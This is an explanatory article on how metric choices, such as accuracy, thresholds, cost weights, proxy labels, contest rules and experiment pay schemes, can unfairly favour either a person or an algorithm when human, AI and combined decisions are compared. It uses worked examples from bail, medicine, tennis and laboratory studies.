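# Fair evaluation of human-AI decision systems: how metrics can disadvantage the person or the algorithm

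## What is being compared when a person and an algorithm are scored?

Evaluating human-AI decision systems means scoring people, algorithms, and people advised by algorithms on the same decisions to find out which arrangement decides best. Researchers have done this for bail hearings, medical diagnosis, loan applications and many laboratory tasks. An evaluator collects cases, records what each arrangement decided, finds out what was true, and computes a metric, the number used to rank them. The ranking can depend on which metric the evaluator picks, and a poor choice can disadvantage the person or the algorithm for reasons that have little to do with how well either one decides.

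Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, distinguish three decision systems. They studied a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw an algorithm's bail recommendation in some cases and not in others. Human-alone is the judge deciding without the recommendation, AI-alone is the recommendation followed automatically, and human-with-AI is the judge deciding after seeing it. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a survey of more than 100 papers, stress that people who receive an algorithm's advice can follow it or ignore it. The Dane County judge's decisions differed from the algorithm's recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in about 25% when the judge had. Human-with-AI therefore has its own error rates, which cannot be calculated from those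 of the other two systems.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) provides names for the results below, which come from comparing these systems in pairs. If human-with-AI beats human-alone, the advice helps the person who receives it, and the result is called human augmentation. Comparing AI-alone to human-alone shows which is more accurate unaided, which matters to anyone thinking of replacing one with the other. The result is called algorithmic advantage if the AI is more accurate and human advantage if the person is. If human-with-AI beats AI-alone, the person adds something to the algorithm, and the result is called AI augmentation. If human-with-AI beats both of the others, the result is synergy, also known as complementarity.

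The result can depend on which comparison is made. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.53). Only 171 effect sizes came with a test of the AI alone, and in those, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35). A manager who read only the first figure would conclude that the combination works. The second suggests that the person or the AI might have done better alone, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the experiments behind it may differ systematically from the rest.

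The oldest of these comparisons, AI alone against a human alone, predates computers. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted favorable factors, out of a list of 21, in the records of Illinois parolees and compared the tally with prison psychiatrists' forecasts. The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 such studies in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) rescored one study that Meehl had first credited to the clinicians, and concluded that the statistical method equaled or beat informal judgment in every case. Grove and Meehl's own meta-analysis covered 136 studies: 64 favored the formula, 64 came out about even and 8 favored the clinician, although the clinicians usually had more information. *Clinical versus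 mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues), the full account of that meta-analysis, put the average advantage of mechanical prediction at about 10%. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) pooled 31 studies with 45,673 judgments of the risk of reoffending, and again found that the tools predicted better than unstructured judgment. Anyone who argues that a metric is unfair to the human has to account for these results.

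### Two ways to be right and two ways to be wrong

Grove and Meehl report that the psychiatrists in Burgess's study were slightly better than the tally at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. But *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) gives figures in which the tally did at least as well as the psychiatrists on both. Either way, predicting success and predicting failure are separate skills, and a single accuracy figure combines them.

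Evaluators separate the two kinds of error with a two-by-two table that compares decisions with outcomes. A case is positive if it has the feature the decision-maker is looking for, such as a disease, or an offense that a defendant would commit if released. Flagging a positive case is a true positive, and clearing it is a false negative, or miss. Clearing a negative case is a true negative, and flagging it is a false positive, or false alarm. In bail decisions, a false alarm is setting cash bail for someone who would not have committed an offense if released, and a miss is releasing someone who is then arrested again.

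Suppose a person and a model each judge the same 1,000 cases, of which 100 are positive.

| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 60 |
| False negatives (misses) | 20 | 40 |
| True negatives | 720 | 855 |
| False positives (false alarms) | 180 | 45 |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 91.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the decision-maker labels positive, and specificity is the share of negative cases labeled negative. Accuracy is the share of all cases decided correctly. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of cases that are positive, which is 10% here.

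Accuracy depends on the base rate as well as on skill, because it equals sensitivity times the base rate plus specificity times one minus the base rate. With 100 positives among 1,000 cases, specificity gets 90% of the weight. A rule that cleared everybody would be 90% accurate, ten points better than the person, but would miss every positive. If half the cases were positive and each side's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the person would still be 80% accurate, while the model would fall to 77.5%. The model is more accurate than the person only when the base rate is below about 43%.

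The model has an algorithmic advantage in the sense of Campagner and colleagues, since it is right more often overall. It fails a stricter condition that they trace to Meehl and call Meehl's Postulate, which requires the algorithm to do better on both the positive and the negative cases. An algorithm that met this condition would outperform the person at any base rate and however the two kinds of error were weighted. Compared with the person, this model produces 135 fewer false alarms but misses 20 more positive cases. The table does not show whether the reduction in false alarms justifies the additional missed cases.

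To settle it, an evaluator needs a loss function, a rule that assigns a cost to each combination of decision and outcome. Ben-Michael and colleagues use a simple one. Correct decisions cost nothing, a miss costs 1, and a false alarm costs some amount ℓ that the evaluator has to choose. The average loss of a system is then

loss = (misses ÷ all cases) + ℓ × (false alarms ÷ all cases).

When ℓ = 1, the two errors are equally bad and the formula gives the ordinary error rate, which is 0.20 for the person and 0.085 for the model. Reporting accuracy therefore means choosing ℓ = 1, even if unintentionally. A different ℓ may change which system is preferred.

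### A score with a dial and an answer without one

Although the table treats both the person and the model as sources of yes-or-no decisions, most prediction models output a score, such as a probability of 0.3, and somebody then sets a threshold above which the score counts as a yes. Lowering the threshold catches more positive cases but raises more false alarms. Each threshold gives one pair of sensitivity and specificity, called an operating point. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots all the operating points a model can reach as its threshold moves. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing earns 0.5 and perfect ranking earns 1. The AUC does not account for base rates or costs. This makes it useful for comparing models in general, but *Human Versus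 Machine* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2021) points out that choosing an operating point for a practical application requires assumptions about both.

So the model's results in the example are for a single threshold. Its owner could lower the threshold until the model also caught 80 of the 100 positive cases, but the table doesn't show how many false alarms it would then raise. If it raised 135, it would beat the person outright, but if it raised 225, the person would be better at that level of sensitivity.

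The person usually has no threshold that the evaluator can adjust. Merry and colleagues describe the problem as comparing a model whose operating point the researcher can choose with people who each have a single operating point, shaped by their experience in practice. A doctor's operating point depends on how bad they consider each kind of error. Suppose a miss counts as a loss of 1 and a false alarm as a loss of ℓ, and the doctor thinks a patient has probability q of being ill. Clearing the patient then carries an expected loss of q, and flagging the patient carries an expected loss of ℓ(1 − q), so the doctor does best to flag whenever q is greater than ℓ/(1 + ℓ). If the two errors are equally bad, that means flagging above 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it means flagging above 10%, and most of the patients just over that threshold will turn out to be healthy. The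 evaluator sees only that the doctor flagged the patient, not the 10% threshold or the nine-to-one ratio behind it.

There is some evidence that real experts work this way. The Stanford medical researcher David Chan studied radiologists diagnosing pneumonia. His estimates, as summarized on the University of Copenhagen's page *David Chan, Stanford University*, suggest that they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. The less skilled radiologists set lower thresholds for diagnosis, which is sensible when they are unsure and a miss is worse. A metric that counts both errors equally would make their caution look like a further lack of skill.

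The asymmetry has exceptions. People can report how confident they are, and an evaluator can use those confidence levels to plot several operating points for one person. Grove and Meehl did something similar when they recoded clinicians' answers of yes, maybe and no as a three-step scale. Algorithms sometimes come with a fixed operating point. The Public Safety Assessment, the tool in the Dane County trial, produces risk scores with up to six levels, but a fixed formula turns them into a recommendation of cash bail or release.

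This asymmetry can hurt either side. An evaluator handicaps the people by tuning the model's threshold to suit the metric without telling them what the metric is. When misses are far worse than false alarms, leaving the model at a default threshold of 0.5 handicaps the model, because a better threshold was readily available.

Asking both sides for probabilities removes part of the difficulty. An evaluator can then apply a scoring rule, which turns an answer and the true outcome into a score or payment. One such rule, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a person answers only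 yes or no, however, the answers have to be scored as forecasts of 1 or 0, and each mistake scores 1. The person in the example therefore gets an average Brier score of 0.20, however doubtful they were about the 200 cases they got wrong.

### When a comparison is unfair

Recht draws a strong conclusion from arithmetic of this sort. Meehl's contest had conditions attached. The question had to have a short list of possible answers, both sides had to work from the same data, and the evaluator had to judge them on their average performance. Sort the cases into groups that look identical in the data, and let q now be the share of positive cases in one group. If every case in the group receives the same prediction p, the group's average score is

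q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0),

where S is the scoring function that the evaluator has picked. The best p depends on q and S and on nothing else. Estimating rates such as q is what statistical methods do, so a statistical method that estimates them well will be hard to beat, almost by definition. Recht calls this metrical determinism: once the metric is fixed, so is the best procedure. He adds that statistical rules can still fail in practice, through poorly chosen data or because the population has changed since somebody fitted the rule.

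If the purpose of a decision is to be right as often as possible across many cases, average accuracy is the correct metric, and a clinician who scores lower on it has done worse. The comparison was therefore not necessarily unfair to the clinicians. When clinicians objected that a particular case was different or that they were surer this time, Meehl replied that one should count how often they are right when they say so, and ignore them if the table still does better. His reply is persuasive when both sides agree on what counts as being right. It is much weaker against a clinician who had a different goal, such as avoiding deaths even if that meant ordering many unnecessary tests.

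A comparison between a person and an algorithm is unfair here if their ranking would change once both were judged on the objective that the decision serves. The objective is what the decision-maker is trying to achieve, including how bad each kind of error is. A crude metric is still fair in this sense if it puts the two in the right order. An unfair comparison can disadvantage the algorithm as easily as the person. Fairness between groups of defendants or patients is a separate topic with a large literature.

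The definition requires somebody to state the objective, which can be the hardest part. A hospital, its insurer and its patients may weigh a missed tumor differently, so the same results can support more than one reasonable ranking. In the example, the model's 11.5-point lead in accuracy is a fair result if a false alarm is about as bad as a miss for the people the decisions are meant to serve. If it isn't, the counts are still good data, but the two kinds of error need to be weighted before the person and the model can be ranked.

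## Why can a metric reward something neither side was pursuing?

A miss might be ten times as bad as a false alarm if a miss leaves an infection untreated and a false alarm leads to a second blood test. If each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 10, the person in the running example, with 20 misses and 180 false alarms, has a total of 380. The model, with 40 misses and 45 false alarms, has a total of 445. The person now does better, although the model was 11.5 percentage points more accurate on the same decisions. Since the model misses 20 more cases and raises 135 fewer false alarms, the person does better whenever a miss counts as more than 6.75 false alarms.

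A comparison like this involves three targets that can all differ: the loss function developers train the model to minimize, the objective the person serves, and the metric the evaluator reports. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) points out that training cannot start until somebody has specified exactly how bad each wrong prediction is. A common choice is log loss, which penalizes a model more heavily the lower the probability it gave to what actually happened. Log loss rewards good probabilities and does not assign separate weights to misses and false alarms. If the developers used log loss and the person worked to the ten-to-one ratio, neither was pursuing accuracy.

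Training data can also be a proxy for what an algorithm's designers hope to capture. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a recommender system that predicts clicks when its designers hope to learn what people prefer. Likewise, an algorithm that automates a radiologist's work may predict the radiologist's quick diagnosis when its designers hoped to capture a considered one.

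It would be easy to conclude that the person was better all along and that accuracy hid it. But the figure of 445 is unfair to the model. Somebody left its threshold at 0.5, which suits accuracy. When a miss costs ten false alarms, the best policy is to flag every case with a probability above 1/11, or about 9%. Suppose that at this threshold the model would miss 15 cases and raise 200 false alarms. (These two figures are invented, but a model with accurate probabilities could produce them.)

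| | Person | Model, threshold 0.5 | Model, threshold 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| False alarms | 180 | 45 | 200 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 91.5% | 78.5% |
| Total cost, with a miss at 10 | 380 | 445 | 350 |

The retuned model has a lower cost than the person but is less accurate. An evaluator who moved the threshold but still reported accuracy would rank the lowest-cost system last of the three.

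The fix is to state the costs first, set the model's threshold to suit them using cases that are not in the test, and tell the people the same costs. 445 is still the right number for a hospital that buys software with a fixed threshold, because the hospital gets the decisions the software makes, however good its underlying scores are. But that number should not be used to argue that people predict better than models.

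### Outcomes that nobody counted

An evaluator can account for some errors being worse than others by using counts already in the table. Correcting the evaluation is harder when the decision-maker cares about something that isn't in the table. Ludwig and Mullainathan call this omitted payoff bias. It arises when an algorithm predicts one outcome, the decision depends on several, and whoever builds or judges the algorithm assumes that only the predicted outcome matters.

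Suppose the 1,000 cases are patients, and the label records only one disease. Of the 180 patients the person flagged by mistake, 80 turn out to have a second disease that the person was also looking for. The model flagged only 5 of those 80, and nobody else has the second disease. If the evaluator counts both diseases, the person's accuracy rises from 80% to 88% and the model's falls from 91.5% to 84.5%. The person then scores higher than the model, even though a miss and a false alarm count equally.

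How much this matters depends on the decision. Ludwig and Mullainathan contrast bail with sentencing, where courts use similar predictions of rearrest. A bail decision should depend mainly on whether the defendant will return to court and whether the public will be safe, so predicting those things gives the judge most of what they need. A sentence also depends on culpability, remorse and what society thinks the offender deserves. A judge who gives a short sentence to a defendant with a high risk score may look like a poor forecaster, even if the sentence was short because the defendant showed remorse.

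The same bias can hurt an algorithm. If its developers trained it to predict missed court dates, a critic who faults it for failing to prevent violence is judging it on an outcome it wasn't trained to predict. Ludwig and Mullainathan propose building a model of the decision-maker's actual objective into the algorithm's design. That is good advice when people can state their objective precisely, but many can't.

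A proxy label causes trouble even when only one outcome matters, because the data record something other than that outcome. In the best-known case, US health systems used a commercial algorithm to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted health care costs. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them, so they looked healthier than they were. Removing the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

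Cost had seemed a good proxy for health by some measures of predictive accuracy, so an evaluator who relied on those measures would have had little reason to question it. But if the evaluator compared this algorithm with a nurse who picks out the sickest patients, and scored both on the following year's costs, the nurse could lose because the sickest patients are not always the most expensive.

The case also shows why a bad label is a poor argument against algorithms in general, since the statistical method could find sick patients much better than its first label allowed. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted costs with predicted health, which made the algorithm less biased.

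### Contests that pay only the winner

A metric can be sound and still reward the wrong behavior once a prize depends on it. The Brier score rewards honest forecasts, but most forecasting contests give the prize to whoever finishes first. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two forecasters, one who thinks an event has a probability of 0.8 and one who thinks it is 0.9. If both are honest, the first forecaster wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports 0.95 instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks is 80% likely. By her own estimate, exaggerating quadruples her chance of winning, even though her expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to about 0.18.

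People do this in practice. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, runs one each year on the US college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told the company that he had modeled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

If an evaluator uses average Brier score to compare people's forecasts from a contest like this with a model's, the people will look overconfident, partly because they exaggerated to improve their chances of winning. The comparison is unfair to the model if the evaluator instead enters a model that reports its actual probability estimates in the contest and judges it by its rank, because entrants who exaggerated and got lucky will finish above it.

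Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for picking the winner can make honesty the strictly best policy in every situation, so changing the scoring formula is not enough. They instead propose a lottery in which better scores give better odds. With two forecasters, each starts with a 50% chance and gains or loses half the gap between their scores. By her own beliefs, the forecaster in the example now has a 50.5% chance of winning if she honestly reports 0.8 and a 49.4% chance if she reports 0.95.

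The weakness of this repair is that a lottery on one event is close to a coin toss, as those numbers also show. A second version holds a separate lottery for every event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches certainty. But in this version, honest reporting is the best strategy only if forecasters don't treat the result of one event as evidence about another. An evaluator who doesn't need a single winner can avoid this problem by paying each forecaster according to their own score.

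### Advice that changes what a person wants to avoid

A recommendation gives a person information, but it can also change what happens to them if they ignore it. A doctor who skips a test and misses a disease may be in more trouble if the software had recommended the test. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this mathematically. In the model, the organization cares only about false positives and false negatives. The person cares about those too, but expects an extra penalty for an error made against the algorithm's advice.

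If a false alarm still counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 10, the hospital wants its doctors to flag patients whose probability of illness is above 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. But suppose a doctor who fears blame counts an extra loss of 10 for missing a disease after the algorithm recommended flagging. The doctor's own best threshold then falls to 1/(1 + 10 + 10), just under 5%, whenever the algorithm recommends flagging. If the doctor considers everything, including the algorithm's advice to flag, and puts a patient's probability of illness at 7%, the doctor will flag the patient even though the hospital would want the patient cleared.

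McLaughlin and Spiess prove that larger penalties of this kind never reduce either how often people follow recommendations or the organization's expected loss. In some settings, the organization does worse with any recommendation than with none. Without the penalty, a recommendation cannot worsen the average results of a person who interprets it correctly. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should give the feared recommendation less often, or give no recommendation when it is uncertain. But they note that pressure to conform may improve decisions if the person's priorities already differed from the organization's.

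This means that a person working with an AI can score badly even when they fully understand its advice. A laboratory study where nobody faces blame also tests a different system from the one in the hospital.

There is fairly good evidence that recommendations work partly through incentives. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied Kentucky, where bail judges already had access to risk scores. In June 2011 a new policy added a recommendation against money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores, which were calculated as before. Lenient decisions in those cases rose by about 50%. If recommendations only provided information, judges who already used the scores should not have changed their decisions. But the policy also required judges to consider the scores, which some had been ignoring, so part of the rise could have come from new information.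 Albright estimates that judges had already used the scores in about 80% of cases, and on that basis attributes a rise of 30–40% in marginal cases to the recommendations.

Her explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame if the release goes wrong. Judges may also have taken the policy as an official view of how lenient to be, which would change their objective even if they did not fear blame. The data do not clearly separate the two explanations.

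*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence on whether people assign blame this way. In it, 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians judged a fictional doctor whose cancer patient came to harm. When the doctor gave a nonstandard dose, US participants rated the decision 5.16 on a seven-point scale of reasonableness if it followed the software's advice and 4.74 if it went against it. German physicians also favored the doctor who followed the software, while German laypeople saw little difference. But when the software recommended the nonstandard dose, all three groups judged accepting and rejecting its advice about equally reasonable. The penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model is therefore plausible when the algorithm recommends the conventional treatment,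 but may be close to zero when it doesn't.

Reviewing decisions afterward can also change which errors people make. In 2006, professional tennis introduced Hawk-Eye, a camera system that lets players challenge line calls. If an official wrongly calls a ball in, a successful challenge usually settles the point. If an official wrongly calls a ball out, play has already stopped, and the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can lead to an argument. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) compared calls with and without the challenge system. For balls landing within 20 millimeters of the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls was 8.6 percentage points higher with the system, and the rate of mistaken "out" calls was 4.1 points lower. Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, but the pattern held, with less precise estimates,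 when the comparison was limited to events observed both with and without it.

Overall accuracy hardly reflects this change in the mix of errors. The error rate within 100 millimeters of the line fell by 1.1 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the mix affects how much the system is worth. If the two kinds of uncorrected error are equally bad and correcting a call costs nothing, a calculation that accounts for the officials' new habits justifies spending about 32% more on review than one that assumes they call as before. If an uncorrected "in" error is more than about four times as bad as an uncorrected "out" error, accounting for the new habits instead lowers the estimated value of review.

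### Help from an assistant with different preferences

Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) show in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* that a mismatch between targets, a problem in every case so far, can sometimes help. In their model, an algorithm narrows a list of options and a person picks from what is left, as when a navigation app offers a few routes. The person has true preferences but does not always recognize them.

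Alice prefers route 1 to route 2 and route 2 to route 3, and only the best route has any value to her. One time in ten she mistakes route 2 for the best, so she chooses correctly 90% of the time on her own. An assistant that shared her ranking would offer routes 1 and 2, the pair she confuses, and leave her at 90%. An assistant that ranked route 3 above route 2 would offer routes 1 and 3, and she would always choose correctly. A metric that scored assistants on agreement with Alice would give the less useful one a higher score.

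Only some disagreements help. Song and colleagues prove that the assistant helps when it reverses the order of the options a person values least, and hurts when it demotes the person's favorite. In one of the models they analyze, disagreement also hurts when the person is very error-prone or when the reversed options are both near the top. These are mathematical results about choosing from a shortlist, so they are weak grounds for building a diagnostic tool designed to disagree with its user.

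When one assistant serves many people, a metric based on total benefit can favor an assistant that leaves some of them worse off than if they had chosen alone. If 99% of users want one thing and 1% want the opposite, the assistant with the highest total benefit will suit the majority and may harm the rest. Song and colleagues simulated this problem using about 5,000 people's sushi rankings, with an algorithm that narrowed five kinds to a menu of three. Across most levels of human accuracy, the menu with the highest total benefit helped substantially fewer people than one that followed the most common ranking. The researchers had to assume how much each person valued each kind of sushi, so the size of the gap means little. But people can clearly gain on average from using AI even when many of them lose.

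### Can an unmeasured goal excuse any mistake?

If every odd decision might reflect fear of blame, an uncounted outcome or an unstated cost ratio, then no evidence could ever show that a person was wrong. Anyone who defends a person's decision by appealing to a hidden goal should therefore have to say what that goal is and what it predicts.

The error counts alone can rule out some of these appeals. If a model misses no more cases than the person and raises fewer false alarms, no weighting of misses against false alarms can put the person ahead. The person's defender would then have to name an outcome that the counts leave out, which an evaluator could measure. Formal tests of whether choices fit any set of preferences extend this reasoning.

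*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) has the data to check an algorithm's choices against more than one measure. A large company trained an algorithm to predict which applicants for software engineering jobs would pass its interviews, then let it overrule experienced recruiters in randomly chosen cases. A recruiter could fairly say that passing an interview is not the point of hiring, but the applicants whom only the algorithm picked did well on other measures too. They were 14% more likely to pass the interview than applicants whom both had picked, 18% more likely to accept an offer, and 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive once hired. The recruiters may have had some other goal, but their choices did not look better on these more obvious ones. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a similar check on a bail algorithm and wrote in 2021 that such checks were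 not yet standard practice.

Changing the consequences of an error also helps to separate goals from mistakes, because someone with a goal should respond even if the evidence about each case stays the same. The Kentucky judges did respond, and the tennis officials made fewer of the errors that cause arguments but more of the other kind. Carelessness would more likely have increased both kinds of error. Tennis is an unusually clear case because the ball is either in or out and officials have little private information. A judge may know something that the data do not record, and acting on it can look like an unusual goal or a mistake until somebody compares the outcomes.

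Decisions that vary with irrelevant circumstances are strong evidence of error. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite research finding that Louisiana judges give sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team loses in an upset. They also cite research finding that immigration judges are 7% less likely to rule for an applicant when the temperature outside is ten degrees higher.

Even when a decision serves a real goal, that goal may not be acceptable. Cowgill's theory of hiring includes a recruiter who privately enjoys choosing a favored type of applicant, and no employer would want the metric to reward that. Elections create a similar conflict for judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly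 afterward. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed. These judges may have been pursuing re-election competently, but a fair comparison would still score them on the legal objective of bail, which Albright gives as the lowest bail that will ensure court appearance and public safety.

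## Are participants in experiments marked on the task they were given?

A judge's objective can be hard to discover, but researchers running a laboratory experiment can choose an objective and tell participants what it is. In many experiments on AI advice, researchers tell participants only part of the objective and then conclude that people decide badly. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue that this conclusion usually doesn't follow, because the participants lacked the information they needed to find the best answer.

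Their argument starts from a definition of a decision problem, which they illustrate with people deciding whether to book a flight. There is an uncertain state, in this case whether the flight will run late. The participant sees a signal, such as an AI's prediction, and chooses an action, to book or not to book. A scoring rule then gives a score to each combination of action and state. In the example the scores could be in dollars:

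| | Flight on time | Flight late |
|---|---|---|
| Book | +0.50 | −1.00 |
| Don't book | −0.50 | +0.80 |

If the flight has probability q of running late, booking earns 0.5(1 − q) − q on average, and not booking earns −0.5(1 − q) + 0.8q. Not booking is better when q is above 5/14, or about 35.7%.

To estimate q, participants also need the joint distribution of signal and state, which is how often each signal occurs with each state. Suppose the signal is only a warning, from an AI with the same error rates as the person in the running example. It warns about 80% of late flights and 20% of punctual ones. If 100 flights in every 1,000 run late, the AI gives 260 warnings and 80 of them are right, so a warning means a 31% chance of a late flight. If half of all flights run late, it gives 500 warnings and 400 are right, so a warning means an 80% chance. Participants should therefore book despite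 the warning in the first case but not in the second. The AI is 80% accurate in both cases, so a researcher who tells participants only its accuracy hasn't given them enough information to decide whether to heed a warning.

### Could anyone have found the best answer?

Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers can call decisions flawed only if a rational person could have worked out the best action from what the study provided. "Best" means best given the information available, not in hindsight. Someone who books a flight with a 10% chance of running late has chosen well even if it does run late.

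When a study meets this condition, researchers can start to ask what went wrong. Suppose participants know that 10% of flights run late, and one of them declines to book after a warning. That is a mistake, and Hullman and colleagues distinguish four sources of loss that could explain it:

- Prior loss: the participant believed that late flights were much more common than 10%.
- Receiver loss: the participant misread the AI's display.
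- Updating loss: the participant combined the base rate and the warning badly, perhaps by taking "80% accurate" to mean an 80% chance of a late flight.
- Optimization loss: the participant arrived at 31% and still picked the wrong action, perhaps through fatigue.

Misunderstanding the instructions could contribute to any of these losses. The participant's choice alone doesn't reveal the cause, but asking the participant for a probability estimate would help identify it. An answer of 31% would point to optimization loss. Hullman and colleagues leave open how to estimate each loss without bias.

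If the researchers never mentioned the base rate, the same choice might not be a mistake. A participant who guessed that half of flights run late was right to heed the warning. A researcher who calls this overreliance on the AI is penalizing the participant for guessing wrong about how the experiment was set up.

The omission also gives the AI an advantage when its performance alone is compared with that of people alone, because developers usually fit a model to labeled examples, which contain the base rate that the participants never learned.

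### Paying by one rule and grading by another

Even fully informed participants can be marked unfairly if researchers pay them by the scores in the table but report plain accuracy. Accuracy gives equal credit for booking a punctual flight and declining a late one, so its cut-off is a 50% chance of lateness. Participants who follow the payoffs will also decline flights with a 35.7% to 50% chance of being late, and most of these decisions will count as errors because the flights turn out to be punctual.

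Suppose 100 flights each have a 40% chance of running late, and 40 of them do. A participant who declines them all earns $2, while one who books them all loses $10. But the one who declined is counted as correct on only 40 flights, and the one who booked is counted as correct on 60. An AI with its threshold at 50% would also book all 100, and would appear to beat the participant who understood the payoffs and declined.

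Flat pay creates a different problem. If participants receive the same amount whatever they answer, the pay gives them no reason to prefer one answer over another, and anyone who came for the money does best by answering quickly. Many participants will try anyway, but the researchers can't tell what they were trying to achieve.

Hullman and colleagues checked how common these problems were in 46 studies from Lai and colleagues' survey. The framework doesn't apply to seven of the studies, which dealt with topics such as perceived fairness or reactions to music recommendations. The other 39 all drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information to find the best answer in at least one condition, and only seven of those did so in every condition. Seven of the 39 used the same rule to pay participants and to grade them, and 14 paid a flat amount.

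An earlier version of the paper, *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024), shows how each study was coded. Only four of the 39 studies both gave participants enough information throughout and graded them by the same rule that set their pay. One of those four is also coded as paying a flat amount, which should have disqualified it by the paper's reasoning.

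The coding took some judgment. Two of the researchers split the studies between them and discussed only the difficult ones together. In a 2024 blog post, Jessica Hullman gave an earlier count for the same sample, with 6 of 35 studies judged adequate. By either count, most of the studies fall short of the standard.

More recent reviews suggest that reporting is still incomplete. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed how researchers paid crowdworkers in 97 studies of human-AI decisions published up to November 2023. Fifty-two mentioned a bonus, most often for accuracy, but only five discussed how the researchers explained the pay scheme to participants. Eight didn't mention pay at all. One study paid a $5 bonus to anyone with accuracy above 65%, so participants who were sure of passing had no financial reason to work on the remaining cases. Another promised a bonus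 to at least the top half of participants and then paid it to everybody.

It is less clear how much the pay rule changes what people do. Kaur and colleagues cite one study in which rewards affected overreliance and another in which the size of the stakes had no effect on trust in a model. A poor pay rule therefore makes a result hard to interpret, but not necessarily wrong.

Studies of AI advice have traditionally paid participants for the accuracy of the final decision, whether they followed the AI or solved the problem themselves. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) compares that rule with bonuses intended to encourage effort, including one worth £0.06 when the AI's confidence is low and nothing when it is high. This bonus could direct people's effort to the cases where it is most useful, but it also changes which behavior pays best. An evaluator who uses such a bonus and then grades on accuracy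 alone is again grading participants on something different from what they were paid to do.

### Asking for probabilities

Hullman and colleagues allow one exception to the requirement that pay and grading use the same rule. Researchers can ask participants for probabilities, pay them by a proper scoring rule, and then grade the answers by some other rule.

This works because a proper rule makes honesty the best policy. If a participant believes that the probability of a late flight is q but reports p, the expected Brier score is

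q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The participant can't change the last term, and lower scores are better, so the best report is p = q. Under some sensible-looking rules, the best report differs from the participant's belief. Suppose the researchers instead penalize the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome. A participant who believes the probability is 40% has an expected penalty of 0.48 for reporting 40% and 0.40 for reporting 0%, so they should report 0%. A researcher who took that report as a sincere belief would diagnose extreme overconfidence.

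An evaluator can turn an honest report of 40% into a decision under any payoffs. The decision is to decline under the flight payoffs and to book under plain accuracy. The evaluator can apply the same cut-offs to the model's probabilities.

Because re-scoring leaves the final choice to the evaluator, someone who estimates probabilities well but acts on them badly will look better than they would in practice. Re-scored probabilities are good evidence of what people believe, but an employer who needs to know how they will decide should also observe some of their decisions.

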